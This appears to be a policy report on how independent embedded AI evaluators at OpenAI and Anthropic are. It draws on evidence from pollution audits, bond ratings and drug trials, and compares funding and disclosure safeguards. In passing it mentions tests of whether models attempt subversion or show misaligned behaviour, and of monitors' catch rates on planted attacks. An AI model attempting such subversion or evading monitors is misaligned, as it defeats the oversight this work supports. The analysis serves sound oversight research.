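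METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that the report understated the acceleration. This criticism is better evidence of METR's independence than the estimate was. Fast progress might worry safety researchers but impress investors, so Anthropic had reasons both to welcome the estimate and to dislike it. Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from METR publicly criticizing its report.

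At OpenAI, METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in one training run, and OpenAI's description of the work lists the records from that run that METR may use. At Anthropic, the question concerned the company's research as a whole, so METR needed evidence from more of the company. That wider access doesn't show that Anthropic is more open in general. METR has finished its Anthropic report, so the heavy redactions there are publicly known, but nobody yet knows how much OpenAI will ask METR to remove.

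Before either arrangement, it was already normal for companies to control what METR disclosed about its work with them. For its risk report earlier in 2026, METR wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. Embedding evaluators has given METR access to more information, but the companies still have a large say in what it can publish.

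### Security reasons and self-protection

Most of the limits in OpenAI's program have a plausible reason. A stolen copy of an unreleased model could do serious harm, and a detailed account of a training method could save a rival months of work. But the same limits would also suit a company that wanted to hide bad news. This table lists signs of self-protection to watch for, though nobody has shown that any of them apply to OpenAI.

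| Limit | Security or intellectual-property reason | Possible sign of self-protection |
|---|---|---|
| Work on company devices | Copies of models and code stay inside the company | OpenAI refuses harmless testing tools that the evaluator needs |
| Approval of the evaluator's staff | The staff will handle secrets | OpenAI rejects a known critic without giving a specific reason |
| A list of approved employees | Evaluators don't hear about unrelated projects | The list leaves out people who did the work under assessment |
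| No access to Slack | Messages include legal, personnel and customer matters | OpenAI also refuses a filtered search of the relevant team's messages |
| No published results on internal-only models | Rivals would learn what is coming | The restriction continues after OpenAI releases the model |
| Redaction | Training methods and unrepaired weaknesses stay secret | OpenAI removes totals or error rates that reveal neither |

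An outsider can also compare a redaction with what OpenAI publishes in its own safety documents, which requires no inside information. If OpenAI announces that one of its monitors caught 98% of test cases, it can't convincingly claim a few months later that a catch rate of 71% is a trade secret, because it has already published the same kind of number.

Another clue to the company's motive is whether it offered a substitute for what it removed. A company with a real security concern will usually accept publishing a range or delaying publication, since either protects the secret, while one that mainly wants to avoid embarrassment gains nothing from reporting the same bad result less precisely. Evaluators would be well placed to report such offers because they take part in the negotiation.

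Anthropic's redactions at METR are hard to judge because safety and commercial interest both give Anthropic a reason to make them. Evidence about how AI speeds up research could help other developers, and many people who worry about AI safety would rather they didn't have it. Keeping rivals from catching up is also good for Anthropic's business. Comparing the redactions with Anthropic's other publications might help a little. Otherwise readers have to rely on METR, which has seen the removed evidence and can say whether a less drastic redaction would have protected it.

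## Evidence from fields where the examined party pays

Nobody has measured how much payment changes an AI evaluator's findings, but researchers have measured its effect on pollution auditors, bond rating agencies and medical researchers, who often take money from the companies whose plants, debts or drugs they assess. Psychologists have also tested whether people in that position know they are biased. The effects range from making up data on a large scale to a slight optimism that may have been justified, so it matters which of these fields OpenAI's program resembles.

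### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, took pollution readings, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's licence for inaccurate reports.

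The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants that disclosed their audit fee paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

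Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They kept 240 plants under the old system and moved 233 to a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits soon after the audit.
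- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors had reported 73% in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

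The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely, which implies a rate of 5% or 6%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of plants in the suspicious band for dust and soot, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

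About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

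The dirtiest plants responded most to honest reports because the regulator was most likely to punish them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%.

### Why the trial can't isolate the effect of payment

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from plants no longer paying their auditors. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some changes to fail on their own. If a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could shop around for a lenient one. If the researchers assigned auditors but nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep making up numbers.

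Two weaker comparisons give some evidence of which measures mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, although their timing was not randomised. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading checked then reported more accurately at other plants, even though those plants were still paying them. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that the prospect of a repeat measurement can improve a report even when the examined company pays.

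The trial therefore doesn't show what would happen if a pool paid Apollo's fee and nothing else at OpenAI changed. The improvement might be small if nobody could check how Apollo interpreted the evidence.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. They once charged investors for the ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the same bond could have one rating paid for by its issuer and another paid for by investors.

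*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Improvements in the economy or companies' finances should have raised Moody's ratings too, so the comparison rules out most explanations that would affect both agencies.

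The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, according to the researchers' summary, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The effect was modest, and S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose lower credit quality gave the issuer more reason to want a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern.

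S&P chose when to switch, though, so this was not a randomised trial. A higher rating also isn't necessarily wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change of business model and found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to investor-paid agencies. Its explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency better access to private information. On this view, the higher ratings reflected knowledge that investor-paid agencies lacked.

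Both findings could be right. An agency with better information could rank companies by risk more accurately and still rate many of them slightly too high. Similarly, working closely with OpenAI may help an embedded evaluator understand the company's models but also make it more generous in close cases.

Later comparisons have not shown that either way of paying produces clearly better ratings. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Among the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. An agency's standards and reputation may matter as much as the source of its fees.

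When investors rather than issuers pay a credit rating agency, the agency has reason to please investors. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. These upgrades suit investors who want the extra income but face stricter capital requirements for poorly rated bonds.

### Drug and device trials

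Drug companies often pay for the trials that test their products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combines studies of whether this affects the results. The 2017 update, by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers. Those papers compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

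The review reports risk ratios, which compare how often an outcome occurred in industry-sponsored studies and in other studies. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
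| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 trials with other funding favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored trials would. Cochrane rates the quality of this evidence as moderate and the quality of the evidence on conclusions as low. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support a claim either way.

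Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry-sponsored and other studies in how well they randomised patients or followed them up. The industry studies more often had satisfactory blinding (keeping people unaware of who was getting which treatment). The standard checklist for bias in trials therefore couldn't explain the industry studies' favourable results.

Sponsors may exert much of their influence before the trial starts. The review lists the framing of the question and the design of the study among the ways a sponsor can affect the outcome, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). For example, a company can run a noninferiority trial, which tests only whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* found that 55 of 57 industry-funded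 trials with this or a similar design got the result the sponsor wanted. Each of those trials could have been honest and competent and still favored the sponsor, because the sponsor had chosen a test its drug was likely to pass.

Sponsorship can also influence how a study's conclusions are written. In the industry-sponsored studies, the conclusions were less likely to match the results, so someone who read only the summary would have come away with too favorable a view.

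These comparisons have two large weaknesses. Companies may pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in, in which case some of the extra favourable results are deserved. The "industry-sponsored" category also includes both trials that a company ran itself and trials it only helped to fund. An outside evaluator at OpenAI has more independence than a drug company's own staff, so the review's averages may overstate the bias to expect from such an evaluator.

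*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* partly separates these arrangements. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of trials with mixed funding. Trials with an industry author also favoured the sponsor more often than trials without one, by a similar margin, but about four in five trials without an industry author still had favourable results. Highly cited trials are probably more successful than most, so these gaps are more informative than the high percentages.

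### Bias without dishonesty

The auditors in Gujarat must have known when they were making up a reading, but a doctor who writes a slightly generous conclusion, or an evaluator who classes an odd transcript as harmless, may believe it completely. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them, an account they call "moral seduction theory".

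The theory grew out of an older complaint about financial auditing. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, points out that audited organisations hire and pay their auditors and can fire them. It argues that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, however sincerely they try.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) compared the public statements and private judgements of participants who were affiliated with someone who had a stake in the answer. The participants' private judgements leaned towards that person's interests, as their public statements did, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

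Hiring honest people is unlikely to solve the problem. Honest evaluators can stop when they notice they are shading a finding, but they won't see anything to correct if they sincerely see the evidence differently. Management And Accounting Web, summarising a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, reports that very little ambiguity is enough to produce biased judgements and that people can't remove the bias even when they try.

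The same article warns that disclosing a conflict might make the bias worse, because auditors who have disclosed one may lean further towards the client. Readers also find it hard to judge how much to discount the report. Apollo and Transluce rely heavily on publicly disclosing their ties and working conditions. That still seems better than the secrecy around FrontierMath, but it may protect their judgement less than they hope.

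Nelson disputed the case against auditors, arguing that people should trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Nelson's call for more data was reasonable, because a short experiment can show that a bias exists but not how large it is among professionals who work in teams, review each other's drafts and expect to defend their findings for years.

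Duflo and colleagues saw their trial as a partial test of whether better incentives could overcome close ties between auditors and clients. The auditors became much more truthful, but that mainly shows that incentives can reduce deliberate fabrication. An incentive to be accurate works less well on people who already think they are accurate, and experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that some bias would remain.

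### How much judgement the findings need

A pollution reading can be checked against a fixed limit, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre. AI evaluators have some measurements of this kind, such as the share of planted attacks that a monitor catches. But Apollo has to decide whether a model "attempted subversion", which requires judgment, much as rating a bond does.

An evaluator's bias causes a larger error when more of the evidence is open to interpretation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain an obvious attempt at subversion and some of the others are ambiguous. A neutral evaluator would count half of the ambiguous transcripts as attempts, while one who leans towards the company would count a fifth. With ten ambiguous transcripts, the neutral evaluator reports 25 attempts and the lenient one 22, an error of 12%. With 200, they report 120 and 60, an error of 50%.

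*Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2019) found the same pattern in bond markets, where the effects of shopping for ratings were strongest among complex bonds that are hard to rate. The results on unconscious bias therefore seem to apply well to Apollo's claims about subversion and METR's search for misaligned behaviour, but less well to a catch rate if the evaluator chose the attacks and defined a catch beforehand.

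### Whether anyone can repeat the measurement

The colleges in Gujarat could visit the same chimney with the same equipment, but typically about ten days after the auditor, and emissions might have changed in between. AI evaluation is technically easier to repeat in some ways, because a saved transcript or checkpoint doesn't change, so two teams can score identical evidence. Even a model that answers differently on each run will give similar rates over enough runs.

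A second team would need OpenAI's permission to see the same confidential records, and outsiders can't arrive unannounced. Data are also hard to get in medicine. In the study of heavily cited trials, only 5 of 409 industry-sponsored trials had made their data available. Most had published a full protocol (the plan for the trial), but the results of those trials favoured the sponsor about as often as the results of the rest. Apollo's promise to describe its methods is useful, but the medical evidence gives little reason to think that publishing methods removes the bias by itself.

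The number of audits also made the checks in Gujarat a stronger deterrent. If an auditor had faked the audits of ten plants and the colleges had a separate 20% chance of checking each one, the auditor would have had about an 89% chance of facing at least one check. Under the same rule, an evaluator that does one large assessment a year would face only a 20% chance. Checking would probably make evaluators more honest too, but a rate of checking that worked for hundreds of small audits might do little for four large assessments.

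### How many clients and evaluators there are

In the trial's first year, 42 firms audited the plants, and they competed hard on price. A plant that disliked one auditor could easily find another, and auditors who skipped the measurements could charge less. OpenAI can't replace METR or Apollo so easily, so they are unlikely to sell it cheap audits with invented results.

Bond rating is a closer match because a few well-known agencies dominate it. *Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings* (2011) describes a "two-rating norm" in the American corporate bond market, under which issuers effectively need ratings from both Moody's and S&P to reach a broad range of investors. An issuer that needs both agencies can't easily punish either. Duflo and colleagues likewise thought auditors in concentrated markets have better reasons to do good work, but added that recent American history showed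 concentration wasn't enough without oversight.

OpenAI does not have to use any particular evaluator, so its evaluators lack the protection that a two-rating norm gives credit rating agencies. They also have few other clients. The small size of the field makes outright fabrication less likely than in Gujarat, but it offers less reassurance against a slight bias in OpenAI's favor.

Kronlund found that bond investors demanded higher yields on bonds whose ratings were probably too generous, so they partly corrected for the bias. They could do this because they had seen thousands of ratings and could watch which companies later defaulted. Readers of the first few embedded assessments will have almost nothing to compare them with.

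### What happens after a bad result

Gujarat's regulator read audits poorly but was willing to punish plants. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the study at least once. A bad finding at OpenAI doesn't automatically lead to a comparable penalty. The Safety and Security Committee could delay a release, and customers or politicians might react, but OpenAI may also decide that the problem is tolerable and carry on.

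The fall in emissions is therefore the trial result that applies least to OpenAI. More truthful assessments of OpenAI would inform the public, but nothing in the trial suggests that they would make the company's models safer unless somebody used them to penalize the company.

The absence of a penalty may also reduce the pressure on evaluators, since companies care most about a verdict when something depends on it. Auditors in Gujarat bunched their invented readings just under the legal limit because exceeding it could bring trouble. Fazeli argues that rules which attach privileges to good ratings encourage inflated ratings, whoever pays the agency. If governments required a favourable assessment before a model could be released, evaluators would probably face much more pressure than the four in this pilot.

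Apollo has to decide whether the evidence supports or refutes four stated claims, so the threshold for refuting a claim works something like a legal limit. A finding that falls just short of that threshold would be much more convenient for OpenAI than one that barely crosses it. Such near misses deserve the same close look that researchers gave the readings in Gujarat.

### Whether the mission offsets the incentive

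An environmental auditor in Gujarat was mostly running a small business, whereas many of the staff at METR and Transluce could earn more elsewhere. People who took a pay cut to find dangerous behaviour seem unlikely to invent reassuring data, so the findings of fabricated data in Gujarat are a poor guide to how they would act.

The case is less clear for unconscious bias. Doctors who run drug trials usually care about patients, and results still favour sponsors, although these studies didn't measure how strongly the researchers felt about their mission. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, affiliation with an interested party was enough to influence judgement. An unpaid evaluator who spends six weeks with OpenAI's engineers and hopes to come back has an affiliation too. METR and Transluce may be less exposed to bias than Apollo, but this research still applies to them even though they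 refused a fee.

Many of the evaluators' donors believe that AI is dangerous, and this belief could cancel the lean towards OpenAI in some cases, but only by luck. The size of each bias is unknown, and the stronger one may differ between questions about subversion and questions about whether OpenAI's staff handled a problem responsibly.

### The size and location of the likely bias

Gujarat's 29% rate of false compliance is almost useless as an estimate for AI evaluators, because it came from auditors who often didn't do the work. The rise in S&P's ratings is a better guide to the size of the risk, because it involved skilled people making difficult judgements for a well-known firm. The shift was small, a fifth of a rating category, and limited to cases where the agency or its client had more to gain. That figure can't be converted into a percentage of missed AI failures, but a similar bias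 at OpenAI would mostly affect close calls, and evaluators would probably still report a blatant case of subversion.

The drug studies are more useful for showing where to look for bias. Evaluators at OpenAI could do an excellent job of testing too narrow a question, as may have happened in the sponsors' noninferiority trials. The dispute over "one part of one model's training" is therefore more worrying than the reported fee. Devji and Busse (2017) also note in *Cochrane in CORR* that sponsors' contracts often limit what academic researchers may publish. Outsiders who want to check for bias should compare the assessment's scope with the claims OpenAI bases on it, and then compare the evaluator's summary with its detailed findings. They can do both without seeing confidential files if the report describes its scope and leaves enough of the findings unredacted.

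## Rules and funding arrangements that could protect independence

OpenAI, Transluce and the AI Evaluator Forum have each written conflict-of-interest rules relevant to the pilot. Transluce's and the Forum's rules mostly require evaluators to disclose their ties rather than end them, and OpenAI still chooses who assesses it.

### Cool-off periods

OpenAI's announcement lists "Conflict disclosures & cool off periods" among its protocols for embedded assessments. A conflict disclosure reveals a tie, such as a shareholding or a former job. A cool-off period is a set time during which people may not move between the evaluator and the company, or work on matters where they have a recent tie.

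A rule that stops former OpenAI staff from assessing the company guards against old loyalties, but it also excludes some of the people who know its systems best. Evaluators' hopes of a future job at OpenAI seem more dangerous, because the company can encourage them during an assessment. Banning evaluators from taking jobs there would guard against this. But Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, so if the ban ended with the pilot, an evaluator who wanted a job at OpenAI would only have to wait until January.

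Transluce's published terms contain no cooling-off period for moves to or from OpenAI. OpenAI's right to screen the embedded staff is unlikely to make up for this, because OpenAI will probably look for conflicts that could hurt OpenAI, such as a tie to a rival. It has little reason to turn away somebody who would like to work there.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. This information comes from METR's own list of disclosures, but disclosing the talks didn't remove the evaluator's reason to please Anthropic. A one-year ban on joining the company would have reduced that incentive.

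Bak-Coleman also describes a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report covering OpenAI. Another had consulted for OpenAI before coauthoring a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model. These cases don't prove leniency, since former employees may be harsher on their old company than strangers would be. Still, scientific journals routinely ask about recent ties. *PNAS*, for example, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

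### Transluce's policy

Transluce's Independence and Transparency Policy bars funding that would give a funder "editorial control over its outputs" or put areas of research off limits. A developer that pays Transluce for an evaluation must disclose the payment, even when it uses the results to satisfy a regulator.

Transluce's policy requires employees, board members and contractors under its direct supervision to report potential conflicts before they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to inform the public. Recusal is automatic only for people who currently work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it. Somebody who left OpenAI last month and kept no such interest wouldn't have to step aside, although Transluce could choose to recuse them or check their work more closely. The policy doesn't define "significant" or limit how much of Transluce's revenue may come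 from developers.

On money, the pilot follows the policy, since Transluce disclosed OpenAI's support before the work began.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to reconcile with the policy. The rule on editorial control covers only "funding", which the policy defines as money, so the ban doesn't break it, because OpenAI is supplying compute instead. But if Transluce took a fee for the fuller assessment in 2027 and OpenAI kept the same ban, Transluce would have to decide whether keeping a whole class of results out of a report counts as editorial control. If it does, it's hard to see why the ban is acceptable when OpenAI supplies compute.

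### AEF-1 and the Forum's letter

According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Transluce therefore helped set the standard it will use to describe its own pilot.

AEF-1 requires an evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and to disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation. The company under evaluation must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* cites a further requirement that evaluators publish rules for handling the vulnerabilities they find.

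Bak-Coleman thinks the AEF-1 standard is full of loopholes. Its checklist covers staff who "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The standard also doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI on that ground alone. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

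These criticisms seem right, and the Forum could address most of them by adding a few questions to the checklist. Bak-Coleman's complaint that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence evaluators is harder to address, because no disclosure rule can prevent this while the company alone grants access.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, goes further than AEF-1. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff. This table compares its main conditions with the published terms of the pilots.

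| Condition in the letter | What is known about the pilots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No payment that depends on findings | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI's 2025 terms ban such payments, but they may not cover the new contracts with Apollo and Goodfire | Met for Transluce, unclear for Apollo and Goodfire |
| No other significant commercial business with the company | Apollo is helping to fix a Codex feature, and Goodfire is debugging training runs on its own platform | Doubtful for both |
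| Several evaluators with different expertise | OpenAI chose four | Met |
| Redactions only for a limited time and for a few critical reasons | OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Not met |
| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | Transluce gives its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with it directly | Largely met |
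| Funding that would survive an unflattering report | Donors fund Transluce and most of METR. Apollo's position depends on its contract | Met for METR and Transluce, unclear for Apollo |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo may speak freely only to staff on an approved list | Not met |

The pilots do better on money, which evaluators can partly settle for themselves, than on access and publication, which OpenAI controls.

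### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure rules assume that readers who know about a tie can allow for it and that an evaluator who has to disclose one will be more careful. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested both assumptions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and guessed its value with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Some of the participants whose advisers benefited from high guesses were told how their adviser was paid.

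Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Those who were paid for high guesses suggested $20.16 if their incentive was secret and $24.16 if the guesser knew about it. Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical, and on average they guessed $6.02 below the advice instead of $3.35. But that extra discount of $2.67 was smaller than the extra $4 of exaggeration, so the guessers who knew about the conflict did worse than those who didn't.

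The experimenters suggested two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount what they said. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

Later experiments were more favorable to disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who expected to disclose tended to avoid the conflict and then gave better advice. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure could reduce bias when it reminded advisers of a duty to put the client first.

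Evaluators at OpenAI resemble the advisers in the later experiments more than the 2005 advisers, who had no profession or reputation to protect. METR and Transluce could have taken cash but declined it. An evaluator also can't add 20% to a finding as easily as an adviser can add it to a guess about coins, because colleagues and OpenAI's staff will check the report against the records.

Even when an evaluator discloses its payment, readers have trouble deciding how much to discount its findings, so disclosure probably helps most before an assessment begins. An evaluator that must announce its exact fee on the first day may negotiate a smaller one or refuse a side contract. Disclosure at the end of the report comes too late to affect those choices.

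### What the law requires

There is little law on who should pay evaluators. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, requires developers of the most powerful models to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer searches properly and finds nobody qualified. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers must describe external evaluations in their model reports.

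The Code still lets the developer choose and pay the evaluator. EU officials know that independence needs more work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. It doesn't require them to hire any, so a company could comply by truthfully reporting that it used none.

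A bill in Congress from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill, argues that groups such as METR, Apollo and Transluce now "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". The bill could bring more money and people into the field, but legal status wouldn't make evaluators independent if companies could still choose a lenient one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

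### A pooled fund with assigned evaluators

In a pooled fund, AI companies pay into a common account, and a third party uses the money to hire evaluators and decides which company each one assesses. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a version of this in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, published in September 2026. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic's policy framework calls for pooled funding along with licensing and safeguards against companies shopping for evaluators.

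Pooling money from several companies weakens the threat of any one company withdrawing its funding. Suppose six companies contribute equally and an evaluator earns $3 million a year from the fund. If OpenAI left in anger, the fund would shrink by a sixth, and the evaluator would lose about $500,000 if the fund spread the cut evenly. If OpenAI paid the $3 million directly, the evaluator could lose all of it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many evaluators are small and therefore vulnerable to this kind of dependence.

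Assigning evaluators also means they can't win the next contract by pleasing the client. But a fund would probably still need someone to repeat the evaluators' measurements, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

OpenAI would reasonably want to vet anyone who handles its unreleased models, but a veto over evaluators could undo much of the benefit of random assignment. Suppose five organisations can do the work and two of them are lenient. A random draw would pick a lenient one 40% of the time. If OpenAI can reject one evaluator without giving a reason, and does so whenever it draws a strict one, the chance of a lenient evaluator rises to 70%, and with unlimited rejections it reaches 100%. A fund could limit this by letting OpenAI reject individual staff on security grounds, but not whole organisations.

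Pooling funds does not change the terms of access or publication unless companies accept conditions on both when they join. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls contracted evaluations "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for research without a contractual relationship with the company. By that definition, none of OpenAI's four evaluators is a third party, because each signed an agreement with OpenAI, including the two that take no cash. A fund could pay the evaluators instead, but they would still need an agreement with OpenAI about its files.

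The cost is small by the industry's standards. Again assuming $30,000 per person per month, a team of 12 at each of six companies would cost about $26 million a year, excluding computing power. That is roughly an eighth of the annual value of Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture.

The bigger weakness of the Federation of American Scientists' proposal is that participation would be voluntary. A company could stay out if it expected harsh findings, or leave after its first bad report.

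### A levy collected by a regulator

A levy prevents companies from withdrawing their funding, because the law requires them to pay. In the United States, public companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, through fees based on their market value. A company that dislikes the inspectors' findings cannot cut its share. This protects the board's independence but not that of the auditors, whom the companies still choose and pay.

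The resident inspectors at American nuclear plants are a closer model for embedded work, and Bak-Coleman notes that embedded evaluation borrows from them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs these inspectors and recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. An inspector's salary therefore depends on the industry as a whole, but the plant's owner can't fire the inspector or set the next one's pay.

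An AI levy would protect evaluators' income better than a voluntary fund and could still pay private groups such as METR. By itself it wouldn't affect access or redaction, but the legislature could set rules for both in the same law. Charging companies per evaluation would give them a reason to lobby for fewer evaluations. Basing the levy on revenue or spending on computing power would avoid this.

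None of these AI proposals includes a compulsory levy. The federal clearinghouse comes closest because it already includes a public body that collects fees. Making those fees mandatory would require an act of Congress, and a regulator that depends on industry fees can become too protective of the industry.

### Donor-only funding

METR and Transluce already work largely this way. Donations keep their salaries from depending on OpenAI, but OpenAI still controls access and redactions, and the donors have their own ties to AI companies.

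Donor funding could be made safer without a change of donors. A foundation could promise five years of money at the start and publish the terms. An evaluator could then be confident that funding would continue after an unflattering report, as the Forum asks in its letter. Evaluators could also ask large donors about their shareholdings. Bak-Coleman complains in the second article that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

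Donor funding would subsidise rich companies' safety checks, so it seems best suited to investigations that no company would commission and to short pilots like Transluce's.

### Government evaluators

Of these alternatives, only government evaluators could directly break a company's control over access, because a state can compel a company to open its files. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most powerful models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Act mentions access through APIs and other technical means, including source code. Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting in April on a draft of the detailed rules, reported that the draft would extend this to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the systems that host the model, and every level of access the developer gives its own staff.

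That is more than OpenAI has offered any of its four evaluators. A public body could also decide for itself which findings are too sensitive to publish, although it might withhold more than a private evaluator would.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes four ways to develop evaluations, including one led by government and another in which government works with contractors. In a contractor model, a public agency could secure access from OpenAI and pay Apollo or METR to use it. Those groups would then worry about pleasing the agency, but the agency has less to lose than OpenAI if a model is found to be dangerous.

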